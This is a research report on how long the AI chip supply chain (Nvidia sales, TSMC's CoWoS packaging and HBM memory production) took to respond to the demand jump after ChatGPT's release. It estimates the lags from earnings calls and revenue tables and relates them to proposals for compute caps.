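# How long AI chip supply took to respond to the ChatGPT demand jump, 2022 to 2025

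## The demand jump and how its delay is measured

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for training or running AI models. The best-known example from these years is the H100, which Nvidia designs but does not manufacture. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculation. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix of South Korea, supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die in the same package. TSMC then joins the two in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and firms such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished accelerators into servers. Demand for accelerators rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and every firm in that chain had to notice the rise, decide to expand, install equipment and deliver.

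How long AI chip supply took to respond to the ChatGPT demand jump matters for AI policy. Some proposals for slowing AI development rely on a compute cap, which is an agreed limit on AI training, on the computing power held or used for AI, or on AI chip production. If such a cap ended, demand would probably return quickly, and the years from 2022 to 2025 give some idea of how fast suppliers could meet it.

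### ChatGPT and the first signs of demand

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview (OpenAI, 2022) and doesn't seem to have expected a rush of users. According to Willison (2023), some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

ChatGPT ran in Microsoft's existing data centres, so gaining a million users did not by itself create chip orders. Demand for new accelerators rose only as Microsoft planned for more load and other companies set out to build similar products. An early sign of this in actual orders came on 13 February 2023, when KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix* (2023) reported surging HBM orders at both memory makers. An industry source told the outlet that HBM3, the generation used in the H100, had reached as much as five times the price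 of the best ordinary memory, and that the market was growing more than twice as fast as the two firms had first predicted.

Nine days later, on 22 February, Nvidia held its quarterly call with analysts. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said that activity around its AI infrastructure had "gone through the roof in the last 60 days" and that the last 60 to 90 days had dramatically changed the company's view of the year, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). Sixty days before the call was 24 December and 90 days before was 24 November, and ChatGPT was released between those dates.

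Chief executives talk up demand on earnings calls, and NVIDIA's accounts did not yet support its chief executive's claim that AI had reached an inflection point. *Nvidia CEO says A.I. has hit an 'inflection point'* (Gordon, 2023) reported quarterly revenue of $6.1 billion, down 21% from a year earlier, with the data-centre business up just 11%. Revenue in the next quarter, which ended on 30 April, was $7.19 billion, still below the $8.29 billion of a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2023). The jump became obvious in the financial figures only with the company's sales forecast of May 2023.

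Outside forecasters also expected modest growth. In April 2023 the market research firm TrendForce expected AI server shipments to grow 15.4% that year (TechPowerUp, 2023). Short supply can also hold shipments down, so this forecast is an imperfect measure of demand. An early-2023 estimate put Microsoft's needs for the year, including ChatGPT, at around 25,000 AI servers (TechPowerUp, 2023). At four to eight accelerators per server, that is 100,000 to 200,000 accelerators for one customer. By August, Pascal (2023) had estimated in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* that known buyers might want about 432,000 H100s in total, worth about $15 billion. He called his inputs guesses and acknowledged some double counting.

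Suppliers saw all of this during a slump. Sales of PCs, phones and games consoles had fallen after the pandemic boom, and Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 46% in the quarter that Gordon described. Worldwide sales of DRAM, the working memory of computers, which includes HBM, fell from $80 billion in 2022 to $51.8 billion in 2023, according to TrendForce estimates in Asia Business Daily's *TrendForce "HBM Share in DRAM Sales to Rise to 20% This Year"* (2024). SK Hynix planned to halve its investment after its first quarterly loss in a decade. TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2023 was down 16.1% in dollars from the previous quarter, and management expected a decline for the full year. In TSMC's *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), its chief executive, C. C. Wei, described AI as an "incremental upside" that helped customers work off their unsold chips, and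 said it was too early to quantify. TSMC's finance chief was tightening capital spending and expected less revenue from advanced packaging in 2023 than in 2022. Jo (2023) found in *Will the rise of ChatGPT save Korea’s chipmakers from mounting inventories?* that the Korean industry hoped for a large new market but expected no immediate relief. The slump left machines idle, which made it easy to raise output for a while, but it also made managers wary of buying more.

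### One accelerator from wafer to server

A supplier with idle machines that decides on the spot still can't deliver the next day, because an accelerator takes months to make.

The logic die starts as a blank silicon wafer that goes through many processing steps. Falan Yinug of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), writing on EMSNow, says finishing a wafer takes 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. The H100 is made with an advanced process, from TSMC's 5-nanometre family.

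Meanwhile a memory maker produces the HBM. Hsu (2025) describes how memory wafers become a stack. The manufacturer etches vertical holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to carry signals through the chip. It then adds wiring and solder bumps, glues the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds it thin from the back, adds bumps to that side, removes the carrier, stacks the dies and molds the stack in resin. One of the two common stacking methods bonds each layer separately under heat and pressure, which lengthens the cycle. According to TrendForce's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024), production takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging of the memory. That is 1.5 to 2 months longer than for DDR5, the standard memory of the period.

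CoWoS packaging and testing come next. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, puts final assembly and test at 4 to 8 weeks for chips in general. Yinug's figures are consistent with that range. He gives up to 26 weeks for a finished chip, and subtracting 20 weeks for the wafer leaves six. CoWoS is more complex than ordinary packaging, so this stage probably takes 6 to 8 weeks, the upper half of ECIA's range.

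Last, a server maker mounts the accelerators, most often eight to a machine, and adds processors, memory and networking. Pascal says an H100 takes about six months from the start of production until it is ready for sale, though he heard this number in a conversation and said he would like to see it confirmed. The six months don't include server assembly, and he gives no separate time for that step or for CoWoS.

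The logic die and the memory can be made at the same time, but packaging can't begin until both have arrived, so the slower part sets the date. The logic die takes 14 to 20 weeks and packaging takes 4 to 8, for a total of 18 to 28 weeks. The memory takes at least 26 weeks, which comes to 30 to 34 weeks or more with packaging. An accelerator therefore takes roughly seven to eight months if everything starts from nothing. Adding all three stages would give 44 to 54 weeks, or ten to twelve months, which is too long because the first two stages overlap. Pascal's six months fits the logic path better than the memory path. One explanation is that Nvidia usually had its memory in stock or on order well ahead, and TrendForce does say that the long HBM cycle pushes buyers to lock in their orders early.

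If every firm had started extra work on the day ChatGPT came out, the first additional accelerators would have left testing between early April and mid-June 2023, provided memory was already in stock. Without memory in stock, they would have left testing from about the end of June. Chips already in production in November 2022 could reach buyers sooner, but they don't count as a response because they would have reached some buyer anyway.

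### Capacity, output, sales and lead time

Capacity is the most a production line can make in a period, usually given in wafers per month. Output is what the line actually makes. In a slump, output falls below capacity, and raising it again is the quick way to get more chips. SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) says a new fab (a chip factory) takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, and that in the short term, increases in production have to come from fuller use of existing fabs. Sales are the revenue a firm books when it delivers, so they depend on prices as well as volumes. Lead time is the wait between order and receipt that a seller quotes to a buyer.

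A hypothetical packaging line shows how much these can differ. The line can process 10,000 wafers a month. Customers order 6,000 a month, each wafer spends two months on the line, and shipping takes another month. At month 0, orders jump to 14,000 a month and stay there. The owner fills the line immediately and buys machines that double its capacity from month 12. Orders beyond capacity join a queue, which grows by 4,000 wafers a month until the new machines run and then shrinks by 6,000 a month.

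| Month | Capacity (thousand wafers a month) | Output | Sales | Lead time for a new order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the jump | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3.0 months |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 3.8 months |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.2 months |
| 12 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5.4 months |
| 14 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 4.8 months |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4.5 months |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.0 months |

There are several correct measures of how long this line took to respond. Output first rose after two months and sales after three, while capacity took twelve. Waiting times didn't return to their old level until month 20, and on the day capacity doubled, a new customer still faced a wait almost twice as long as before. A comparison between two suppliers is therefore misleading if it uses output for one and capacity for the other.

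### Four lags and one clock

The delay at any one supplier has four parts. The recognition lag is the time from the demand jump until the supplier sees it in its own orders. The decision lag runs from then until the supplier commits to expand. The implementation lag runs from that commitment until the added capacity starts producing, and it depends heavily on how fast equipment makers deliver. Tech Wire Asia's *Chip shortage* reported in 2022 that the average wait for chipmaking equipment had risen from three or four months to between ten and twelve. For HBM lines, TrendForce's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%* (2023) estimated 9 to 12 months for delivering and testing the equipment. The delivery lag runs from the added production until buyers have working machines. It includes every production step after the new line, so for an HBM maker it includes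 CoWoS, testing and server assembly.

The first two lags are the hardest to measure. Much of the evidence comes from quarterly earnings calls, so a firm may have known something for up to three months before its managers said it in public. Sometimes a call allows more precise dating. On 20 April 2023, Wei told analysts that a customer had phoned within the last two days to ask for a big increase in CoWoS capacity, and that TSMC was still evaluating the request.

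The four lags follow each other within one firm and roughly add up, but they overlap across firms, much as the logic die and the memory do. Suppose a packaging firm needs 5 months to notice and decide and 12 to install, while a memory maker needs 3 and 10. The memory expansion is ready at month 13 and the packaging expansion at month 17, so the combined delay is 17 months, not the sum of 30, and speeding up the memory maker would not shorten it. Recognition is partly an exception because the news travels along the chain. TSMC hears from Nvidia, which must first hear from its own customers, so those waits do add up.

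For every supplier, months are counted from 30 November 2022. The report of surging HBM orders on 13 February 2023 came after 2.5 months, Nvidia's call after 2.8 and TSMC's after 4.6. When only the quarter of an event is known, the number of months is given as a range.

Other starting dates are defensible. Huang's "last 60 days" points to late December, which would shorten every total by a little under a month. Starting from the HBM orders of mid-February would shorten them by two and a half months. Starting from GPT-4, the much stronger model that OpenAI released in mid-March 2023, would shorten them by three and a half months, and starting from the phone call to TSMC by slightly more than four and a half. A later start is defensible because suppliers can't fill orders that customers haven't placed, so part of the early delay is due to the buyers. One could also argue for an earlier start,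 because the model series behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022 and OpenAI and Microsoft knew what it could do. But the betting pool suggests that even insiders didn't foresee the jump.

This report measures the delay from the release of ChatGPT, which has an exact, public date and came before the orders it set off. Starting from the first large order would set the recognition lag, the time suppliers took to notice the demand, to zero by definition, and that lag is part of the question. The choice of start date can completely change the recognition lag, but for expansions that took a year or more it changes the total without affecting the overall conclusion. A reader who prefers another start date can subtract the same number of months from every total, and the differences between suppliers will stay the same.

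## Nvidia: from customer orders to higher sales

Nvidia sells a large share of its accelerators to a few cloud companies, so it heard about the new demand before its suppliers did. Huang had already changed his view of the year by the February 2023 earnings call, but Colette Kress, the finance chief, gave a more mixed account, according to AllMind AI's *NVDA Q4 2023 Earnings Call* (2023). Cloud companies had bought less than Nvidia expected in the previous quarter because some of them paused at the end of the year to rework their building plans. She attributed this to timing and expected strong growth in data-centre sales, but she forecast total revenue of only $6.5 billion for February to April, 7% more than the quarter before. So Nvidia had noticed the demand within three months, but either it wasn't sure how large the demand was or it couldn't fill much of it that soon.

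On 24 May 2023, 5.8 months after ChatGPT's release, NVIDIA (2023) reported data-centre revenue of $4.28 billion for February to April. It forecast total revenue of $11 billion for May to July, 53% more than total revenue in the previous quarter. Huang said that the company was "significantly increasing our supply to meet surging demand", and Kress told analysts that Nvidia had secured much larger supply for the second half of the year.

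Nvidia must have started making most of the chips behind that forecast well before announcing it. The forecast quarter ended on 30 July, less than ten weeks after the call, and making and packaging a logic die takes at least 18 weeks. Any chip Nvidia sold by 30 July therefore started as a wafer by about 26 March. Some of those wafers were probably planned before ChatGPT. If Nvidia also added wafers in response to ChatGPT, it did so within four months of ChatGPT's release, before the mid-April request to TSMC for more packaging capacity, which probably also came from Nvidia.

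### What Nvidia promised to buy

Nvidia's quarterly reports give the value of the components and manufacturing capacity it has committed to buy but not yet received, and the amount it has paid suppliers in advance. The figures below come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*, *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* and *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*.

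| Date | Months after ChatGPT | Purchase and capacity commitments | Prepaid supply agreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 April 2023 | 5 | $7.27 billion | $3.40 billion |
| 30 July 2023 | 8 | $11.15 billion | $3.81 billion |
| 28 January 2024 | 14 | $16.1 billion | $5.0 billion |

Nvidia's commitments rose 53% between the end of April and the end of July 2023, which the company attributed largely to the long-term supply needs of its data-centre products. Nvidia therefore ordered heavily in months 5 to 8, a little after the request to TSMC. The commitments were not all fully binding. According to the note on commitments in the April filing, which CapEdge reproduces, some agreements with contract manufacturers let Nvidia cancel, reschedule or adjust its orders.

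The prepayments are weaker evidence of a response to ChatGPT. From February to April 2023, all of Nvidia's prepaid expenses and other assets used only $215 million of cash, against $1.26 billion a year earlier. Most of the $3.40 billion was therefore probably in place before February, perhaps left over from the earlier chip shortage. NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Report* describes the company's 2022 supply chain as having swung "from severe shortage to excess". Some of what Nvidia reserved during the shortage may have helped it when demand returned.

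Commitments can also fall while a company is still expanding. NVIDIA's fell in the quarter to January 2024, which it attributed to shorter lead times for some components. For example, a buyer that needs $5 billion of parts a quarter and must order four quarters ahead has $20 billion of open orders. If the lead time shortens to three quarters, open orders fall to $15 billion, but the buyer still receives as many parts. In the same results season, Kress said the supply of Hopper products (the family that includes the H100) was improving, according to the call transcript from Rev (2024).

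Nvidia kept ordering much further ahead as the boom continued. In January 2026 it had $95.2 billion of supply-related commitments, according to NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, and said it had secured inventory and capacity to meet demand beyond the next several quarters. Nvidia used a different label for its 2023 total, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain most of the thirteenfold increase.

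### Data-centre revenue by quarter

Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its quarters end in April, July, October and January, as Our World in Data's *NVIDIA Quarterly Revenue by Market Segment* (2026) sets out. The last full quarter before ChatGPT was August to October 2022. Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue minus the other three quarters gives $3.83 billion for that quarter, and the table uses this figure as the starting level. The values up to January 2024 come from the finance chief's commentaries, and the later ones come from Nvidia's own table of quarterly revenue. Data-centre revenue includes networking equipment as well as accelerators.

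| Quarter | Months after ChatGPT at quarter's end | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Multiple of starting level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aug–Oct 2022 | before release | 3.83 | 1.0 |
| Nov 2022–Jan 2023 | 2 | 3.62 | 0.9 |
| Feb–Apr 2023 | 5 | 4.28 | 1.1 |
| May–Jul 2023 | 8 | 10.32 | 2.7 (first above 2) |
| Aug–Oct 2023 | 11 | 14.51 | 3.8 |
| Nov 2023–Jan 2024 | 14 | 18.40 | 4.8 |
| Feb–Apr 2024 | 17 | 22.56 | 5.9 (first above 5) |
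| May–Jul 2024 | 20 | 26.27 | 6.9 |
| Aug–Oct 2024 | 23 | 30.77 | 8.0 |
| Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 26 | 35.58 | 9.3 |
| Feb–Apr 2025 | 29 | 39.11 | 10.2 (first above 10) |
| May–Jul 2025 | 32 | 41.10 | 10.7 |
| Aug–Oct 2025 | 35 | 51.22 | 13.4 |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 38 | 62.31 | 16.3 |

Sales barely moved for five months and then more than doubled in one quarter. With the weak quarter from November 2022 to January 2023 as the base, revenue reaches five times the base one quarter sooner, but the timing of the other two milestones doesn't change.

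After the jump, revenue grew fairly evenly, by between $3.7 billion and $4.8 billion in each of the next six quarters and by $4.2 billion on average. That looks more like suppliers adding capacity at a steady rate than buyers changing how much they want. It also fits the August 2023 call excerpted on CapEdge, in which Kress told analysts she expected supply to increase each quarter through the next year.

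### Why sales jumped before packaging capacity doubled

The jump from $4.28 billion to $10.32 billion happened even though TSMC had not yet doubled its CoWoS capacity by July 2023, and most of the extra revenue came from products that need CoWoS. NVIDIA reported that compute revenue, which is mainly accelerators and the boards that carry them, grew 157% from the quarter before and that networking revenue grew 85%. Those rates mean that compute revenue rose from roughly $3.3 billion to $8.6 billion, while networking added less than $1 billion of the $6 billion increase.

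The H100 was already in production, which helped a lot. Kress said in February 2023 that it already brought in much more revenue than its predecessor, the A100, in the second quarter of its ramp (November 2022 to January 2023). Nvidia didn't have to design a product or teach TSMC to make one. Data-centre supply had also been tight before the boom. On an August 2022 call summarised in MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022), Nvidia blamed supply-chain constraints for holding back data-centre sales. Nvidia would probably have sold more accelerators in 2023 even without ChatGPT, although its own February forecast was nowhere near a doubling.

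Existing stock explains much less of the jump in sales. Nvidia's inventory fell from $5.16 billion in January 2023 to $4.61 billion in April and $4.32 billion in July. Companies value inventory at cost, so the $0.29 billion fall in the quarter when sales jumped could have added about $1 billion to accelerator sales at that quarter's average margin, if all of it was accelerators. Nvidia may have used more accelerator parts than this while its other stock grew, which the total would not show. Days of inventory (how long the stock would last at the current rate of sales) fell much faster, from 165 to 97, but mainly because sales rose. DIGITIMES quoted the analyst Andrew Lu as expecting a further decline unless TSMC expanded CoWoS quickly.

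The flow of newly made goods did rise, nearly doubling in one quarter. Nvidia's cost of sales was $2.54 billion in February to April and $4.05 billion in May to July. Subtracting the fall in inventory puts the goods that arrived in each quarter at about $2.0 billion and then $3.75 billion. These values are rough because cost of sales contains a few items that aren't goods. Suppliers had to begin this work much earlier. A chip that took the full 28 weeks and sold in early May started as a wafer in mid-October 2022, before ChatGPT, while the most recently made chips were started after Nvidia had noticed the demand.

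Nvidia also beat its forecast by $2.5 billion, and the extra sales had to come from work already under way on 24 May. Nvidia may have forecast cautiously. Faster processing could also have contributed. Kress said in August that Nvidia was lowering cycle times, according to excerpts on CapEdge. If a production line cuts the time per chip from 24 weeks to 20 without slowing its intake, customers receive a one-time gain of four weeks' output, with no new machines.

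The chips still had to be packaged, but the packaging lines probably had some spare capacity, since TSMC had expected its packaging revenue to fall in 2023. Nvidia could also earn more from the packaging it already had by making H100s in place of A100s, since both use CoWoS. This was already happening, as A100 revenue had begun to fall by January. In August, Kress said that Nvidia had qualified additional capacity and suppliers for steps such as CoWoS, according to DIGITIMES. It is less clear whether other TSMC customers gave up packaging slots to Nvidia, and the sales figures can't show this.

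Yole Group, a market research firm, concluded from these results and the next forecast that supply did not significantly constrain Nvidia. It noted that graphics chips made up less than 11% of processor wafer volume in 2022, but also that packaging and memory added difficulty. This is a reasonable argument about wafer supply, but it doesn't show that Nvidia could meet its orders. Sales can more than double while orders grow even faster, and by late 2023 buyers faced waits of most of a year for H100 servers.

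Higher prices and a shift toward higher-margin products account for part of the rise. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, rose from 64.6% before the jump to 70.1% after it. Revenue per dollar of cost therefore rose 18%, from $2.83 to $3.34. Cost of sales rose 59%, and the two increases multiply to give the 88% growth in total revenue. Part of the 18% came from the change in products sold, because accelerators have higher margins than gaming chips and made up more of the total. Part of the 59% reflects a higher cost per chip, since an H100 costs more to make than an A100. But the 59% understates the growth in data-centre goods, because Nvidia's other businesses grew only 9% in the quarter.

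Nvidia didn't need twice the packaging capacity to multiply its compute revenue by 2.6. For example, selling 1.9 times as many accelerators at 35% more revenue each would produce that growth. These two figures are illustrative, not estimates.

### How much of the growth was units

Nvidia's releases for 2023 give revenue but not how many accelerators it shipped, so any split between units and price relies on outside estimates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*, the research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold nearly half a million A100s and H100s in the third quarter of 2023 and expected it to sell more in the fourth. Nvidia's reported growth rates imply compute revenue of about $11.9 billion for August to October. That is roughly $24,000 per accelerator, or a bit less, since compute revenue includes some other products.

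The half-million estimate is uncertain. It covers only H100s in the headline, but both A100s and H100s in the article. Omdia put Microsoft and Meta at up to 150,000 H100s each and Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent at 50,000 each. Those six customers would account for all 500,000, leaving none for anyone else, so the customer numbers probably cover more than one quarter or the total is too low.

Compute revenue grew about 3.6 times between February–April and August–October 2023. If average revenue per accelerator was the same in both periods, units also grew 3.6 times, from about 140,000. If it was 40% lower in the spring because more of the chips were A100s, units grew about 2.1 times, from about 235,000. The 40% is a guess, chosen to allow for a large shift in the mix. An error in Omdia's count would change the numbers of accelerators but not these growth rates, which depend only on total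 revenue and the assumed change in revenue per accelerator. Even at the lower rate, extra units contributed more to the growth than extra revenue per unit did.

A full-year comparison supports the same conclusion. Between the quarter ending in January 2023 and the one ending in January 2024, Nvidia's total revenue grew 3.65 times and its cost of sales 2.4 times. Revenue per dollar of cost rose by about half, partly because of what Nvidia called favourable component costs. Most of the rise in revenue therefore reflected more goods or goods that cost more to make, but treating the whole increase as extra chips would overestimate how fast the factories responded.

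### The Blackwell delay

Nvidia announced Blackwell, the generation of accelerators after Hopper, in March 2024. In May, Huang told analysts that production shipments would start in the May–July quarter and ramp up in the August–October quarter. In August, Nvidia disclosed that it had changed a mask for the Blackwell chip to improve its yield, the share of finished chips that work, and that it now planned to begin the production ramp in the November–January quarter. A mask is a patterned plate that a lithography machine uses to print one layer of the circuit onto the wafer. Huang later said that the chips functioned but a design flaw had kept the yield low, and that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault.

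A new mask can't repair wafers that already carry the faulty layer, so TSMC had to use it to print that layer on other wafers, then take those through the remaining steps and packaging. By Nvidia's dates, the ramp moved from August–October to November–January, a delay of about three months.

Blackwell's late start hardly shows in Nvidia's total sales. Nvidia kept selling Hopper accelerators, and data-centre revenue grew by $4.5 billion in August to October 2024, slightly more than the average quarterly increase in the boom so far. Fortune (2024) reported that four unnamed customers had brought in 46% of Nvidia's revenue in the previous quarter, so sales could have dropped if even one of them had skipped Hopper and waited for Blackwell. Blackwell brought in about $11 billion from November to January, nearly a third of data-centre revenue. An earlier start would probably have added less than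 that to the August to October quarter, because Blackwell would have competed with Hopper for memory and packaging.

The slowdown came later, when revenue grew by only $3.5 billion in February to April 2025 and $2.0 billion in May to July. If it had kept growing by $4.2 billion a quarter, it would have reached $44.0 billion in May to July, $2.9 billion more than it did, a gap equal to about two months of growth. The switch to Blackwell may have caused some of the gap, because server makers had to learn to build more complicated new machines. But in April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a Hopper accelerator that Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in May to July. That is more than the entire gap, so the switch may not have delayed Nvidia's total sales, and two months is a reasonable upper limit on the delay, measured against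 the earlier trend. Growth then sped up to more than $10 billion in each of the next two quarters.

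## TSMC's advanced packaging: from a phone call to doubled capacity

Nvidia got through the summer of 2023 mostly on TSMC's existing CoWoS lines, but its growth after that needed new ones. TSMC had to decide on them during a slump. A CoWoS shortage threatened most of Nvidia's growth but only a few percent of TSMC's sales. Advanced packaging, which includes CoWoS and other services, brought in about 7% of TSMC's revenue in 2022, and in April 2023 the company expected 6 to 7% for that year. That share of its $16.7 billion first-quarter revenue would be $1.0 to $1.2 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business sold $4.28 billion in roughly the same months.

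### The April request and the July commitment

On the April 2023 call where Wei mentioned the customer's request for more CoWoS, Wendell Huang, the finance chief, attributed the expected fall in packaging revenue to customer demand. He still expected packaging to grow slightly faster than the whole company over about five years. An analyst asked how quickly TSMC could get equipment if demand recovered. Wei said the company had kept the flexibility to expand quickly despite its spending cuts and was preparing for this with its suppliers.

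On 20 July 2023, 7.6 months after ChatGPT's release, Wei told analysts that CoWoS capacity was very tight and that TSMC could hardly meet its customers' needs in full, although it had no trouble making the logic wafers. He expected the tightness to ease somewhat in 2024, "probably towards the end of next year", according to TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023). Asked how much capacity TSMC was adding, he said roughly "2x", which could have meant tripling the existing capacity. TSMC later corrected the transcript to say that CoWoS capacity would double in 2024 compared with 2023.

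TSMC was cutting back almost everywhere else. On the same call, it lowered its 2023 revenue forecast to a decline of around 10% and said it expected capital spending near the bottom of its $32 billion to $36 billion range. Packaging needed little of that money. Leading-edge chipmaking took 70 to 80% of the budget, specialty chips took 10 to 20%, and packaging shared the rest with several other items, so the cost of the new lines was probably not the main obstacle.

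### Doubts about the demand

A Morgan Stanley analyst asked how TSMC could tell whether the AI demand was real when customers were booking capacity so aggressively. Buyers in a shortage have a reason to order more than they need. If four buyers each need 100 wafers but expect to receive half of what they order, each orders 200, and the supplier sees orders for 800 wafers when the buyers need only 400.

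Mark Liu, the chairman, answered that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" to the long term, and that TSMC couldn't predict, even for the next year, whether demand would continue or flatten out. Wei agreed about the long term. In its model, TSMC assumed that a certain share of data-centre processors would be AI processors, but it had not yet fitted the model to actual data. Liu thought AI chips would displace ordinary server processors while cloud companies' budgets were fixed. He expected those budgets to grow once AI services earned revenue, so the long-term case for new capacity depended on income those services had yet to produce.

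Wei said TSMC estimated its customers' packaging needs from the work they had placed in the front end, where it makes the logic dies. This gave TSMC a way to check the orders, because a customer that exaggerated its packaging needs would also have to buy wafers it couldn't use, or TSMC would notice the mismatch. When another analyst raised the risk of building too many packaging lines, Wei said overcapacity was "not today's concern".

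The doubts probably caused little delay, since TSMC took at most three months to go from evaluating the request to promising to double capacity. They may have had more effect on the size of the first expansion. A company that orders too few machines has to order again later and wait for delivery a second time.

TSMC's forecasts show how far it underestimated demand. In July 2023, AI processors for servers made up about 6% of its revenue, and TSMC expected them to reach a low-teens percentage within five years. Nine months later, according to the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), it expected them to reach that level in 2024. Still, a better forecast would have increased capacity in 2024 only if equipment makers could have delivered more machines.

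### What a new packaging line needs

In CoWoS, machines bond the logic die and the HBM side by side onto an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The interposer is still part of a larger wafer at this point, so the industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers. Other machines fill the gaps with resin, grind the wafer thin, cut it into separate packages and mount each one on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. The slowest step limits the whole line, so if TSMC bought bonding machines for 2,000 more wafers a month but inspection machines for only 1,000, its capacity would rise by 1,000 wafers a month.

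The longest wait is usually for the machines. Press reports in March 2024 described new TSMC orders for CoWoS tools, with delivery in the fourth quarter of that year. That is a wait of six to ten months, or longer if TSMC placed the orders before March. Six to ten months is somewhat shorter than the average wait for chipmaking equipment during the 2022 shortage, which was ten to twelve months.

Once the machines arrive, technicians connect them to power, gas, water and drainage in a clean room and then calibrate them. This takes specialised workers, and a shortage of them can delay a whole factory. In April 2023 TSMC expected its first Arizona fab to start production in late 2024, but by July it had moved the date to 2025 because it couldn't find enough people who knew how to install the equipment. That was a logic fab in a place where TSMC had little experience, so packaging lines in Taiwan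 probably had less trouble finding installers.

TSMC then has to qualify the line by running test wafers and showing that the finished packages work and will last. Both TSMC and its customers have reason to be careful, because a faulty package can waste a good logic die and several stacks of expensive memory. Yield also tends to improve after production starts. For example, if a line processed 1,000 wafers a month with 25 packages on each, raising yield from 80% to 95% would increase its monthly output of good packages from 20,000 to 23,750, a gain of 19% without any new machines.

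Assuming installation and qualification together take one to three months, a new line starts producing 7 to 13 months after TSMC orders the tools. TrendForce's estimate of 9 to 12 months for delivering and testing HBM equipment falls within that range. On this timing, most of the tools in the March 2024 reports added to capacity in 2025, so TSMC was buying tools for its next expansion before it had finished the first.

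### How the plans grew

| Date | Months after ChatGPT | Capacity | Shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 April 2023 | 4.6 | Evaluating a customer's request for a big increase | None mentioned for CoWoS |
| 20 July 2023 | 7.6 | To double in 2024 compared with 2023 | To ease somewhat, probably towards the end of 2024 |
| September 2023 | 9 to 10 | Expansion under way | About 80% of needs met, relief in a year and a half |
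| 18 April 2024 | 16.6 | Probably to more than double in 2024 | Capacity still not enough |
| 17 October 2024 | 22.6 | More than doubled, and to double again | More expansion needed in 2025 |
| 16 October 2025 | 34.5 | To grow further in 2026, no figure given | Capacity still very tight |

The September 2023 entry is Liu's public estimate, and the others come from TSMC's earnings calls.

TSMC publishes no wafer counts for CoWoS, so its plans are easiest to compare as multiples. In mid-2023 the company planned to reach twice its 2023 capacity in 2024, and by April 2024 it expected to exceed that. The original plan could refer to average capacity over each year or to capacity at year-end. If it meant the average, and capacity grew evenly during 2024, TSMC reached twice the 2023 average around the middle of that year. If it meant year-end capacity, TSMC could have met the plan as late as December.

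Nvidia's sales are a rough check on these claims. Its data-centre revenue grew 2.4-fold, from $47.5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2024 to $115.2 billion in the next. That is consistent with TSMC more than doubling its capacity, but revenue isn't a count of chips, and other companies use CoWoS too. Wei told analysts in April 2024 that TSMC also sent some work to outside packaging firms, so customers had access to more packaging than TSMC's own lines could provide.

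Whether capacity doubled again in 2025 is less clear. On the October call, *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst recalled TSMC's talk of doubling CoWoS capacity and said even that didn't seem to be enough. Wei replied that the company was still working to add capacity in 2026 and would probably give a number the following year. He didn't say whether it had met the 2025 goal.

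Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by a factor of 1.7 in the financial year that ended in January 2026, but TSMC could still have met its goal of doubling capacity. Blackwell accelerators join two large logic dies in one package, so fewer packages fit on each wafer, and packaging capacity measured in wafers can grow faster than the number of accelerators. Nvidia also lost sales because of the restrictions on China.

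TSMC's budgets are consistent with a large expansion in 2025. For 2024, it set aside about 10% of a budget of $28 billion to $32 billion (roughly $3 billion) for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. For 2025, it planned to spend 10 to 20% of $40 billion to $42 billion ($4.0 billion to $8.4 billion) on the same items. Some of the increase may have gone to testing or masks rather than packaging.

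### The three lags

| Lag | Months | What sets the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | 3.8 to 4.6 | Possible extra wafer orders by 26 March 2023, or the phone call in mid-April |
| Decision | 0 to 3.8 | TSMC committed to expand at some point between its April and July calls |
| Implementation, first new line | 7 to 13 | Tool delivery plus one to three months to install and qualify |
| Implementation, doubled capacity | 11 to 20 | Capacity doubled between the middle and the end of 2024 |
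| ChatGPT to doubled capacity | 19 to 25 | Same dates for the doubling |

The decision lag was probably one to three months. TSMC was still evaluating the request on 20 April, and planning to double a business usually takes at least a few weeks. Kress said on 24 May that Nvidia had secured much larger supply for the second half of 2023, so TSMC had probably promised something by then. TSMC could have expected to supply this mainly from existing lines, because machines ordered in May were unlikely to be producing before December.

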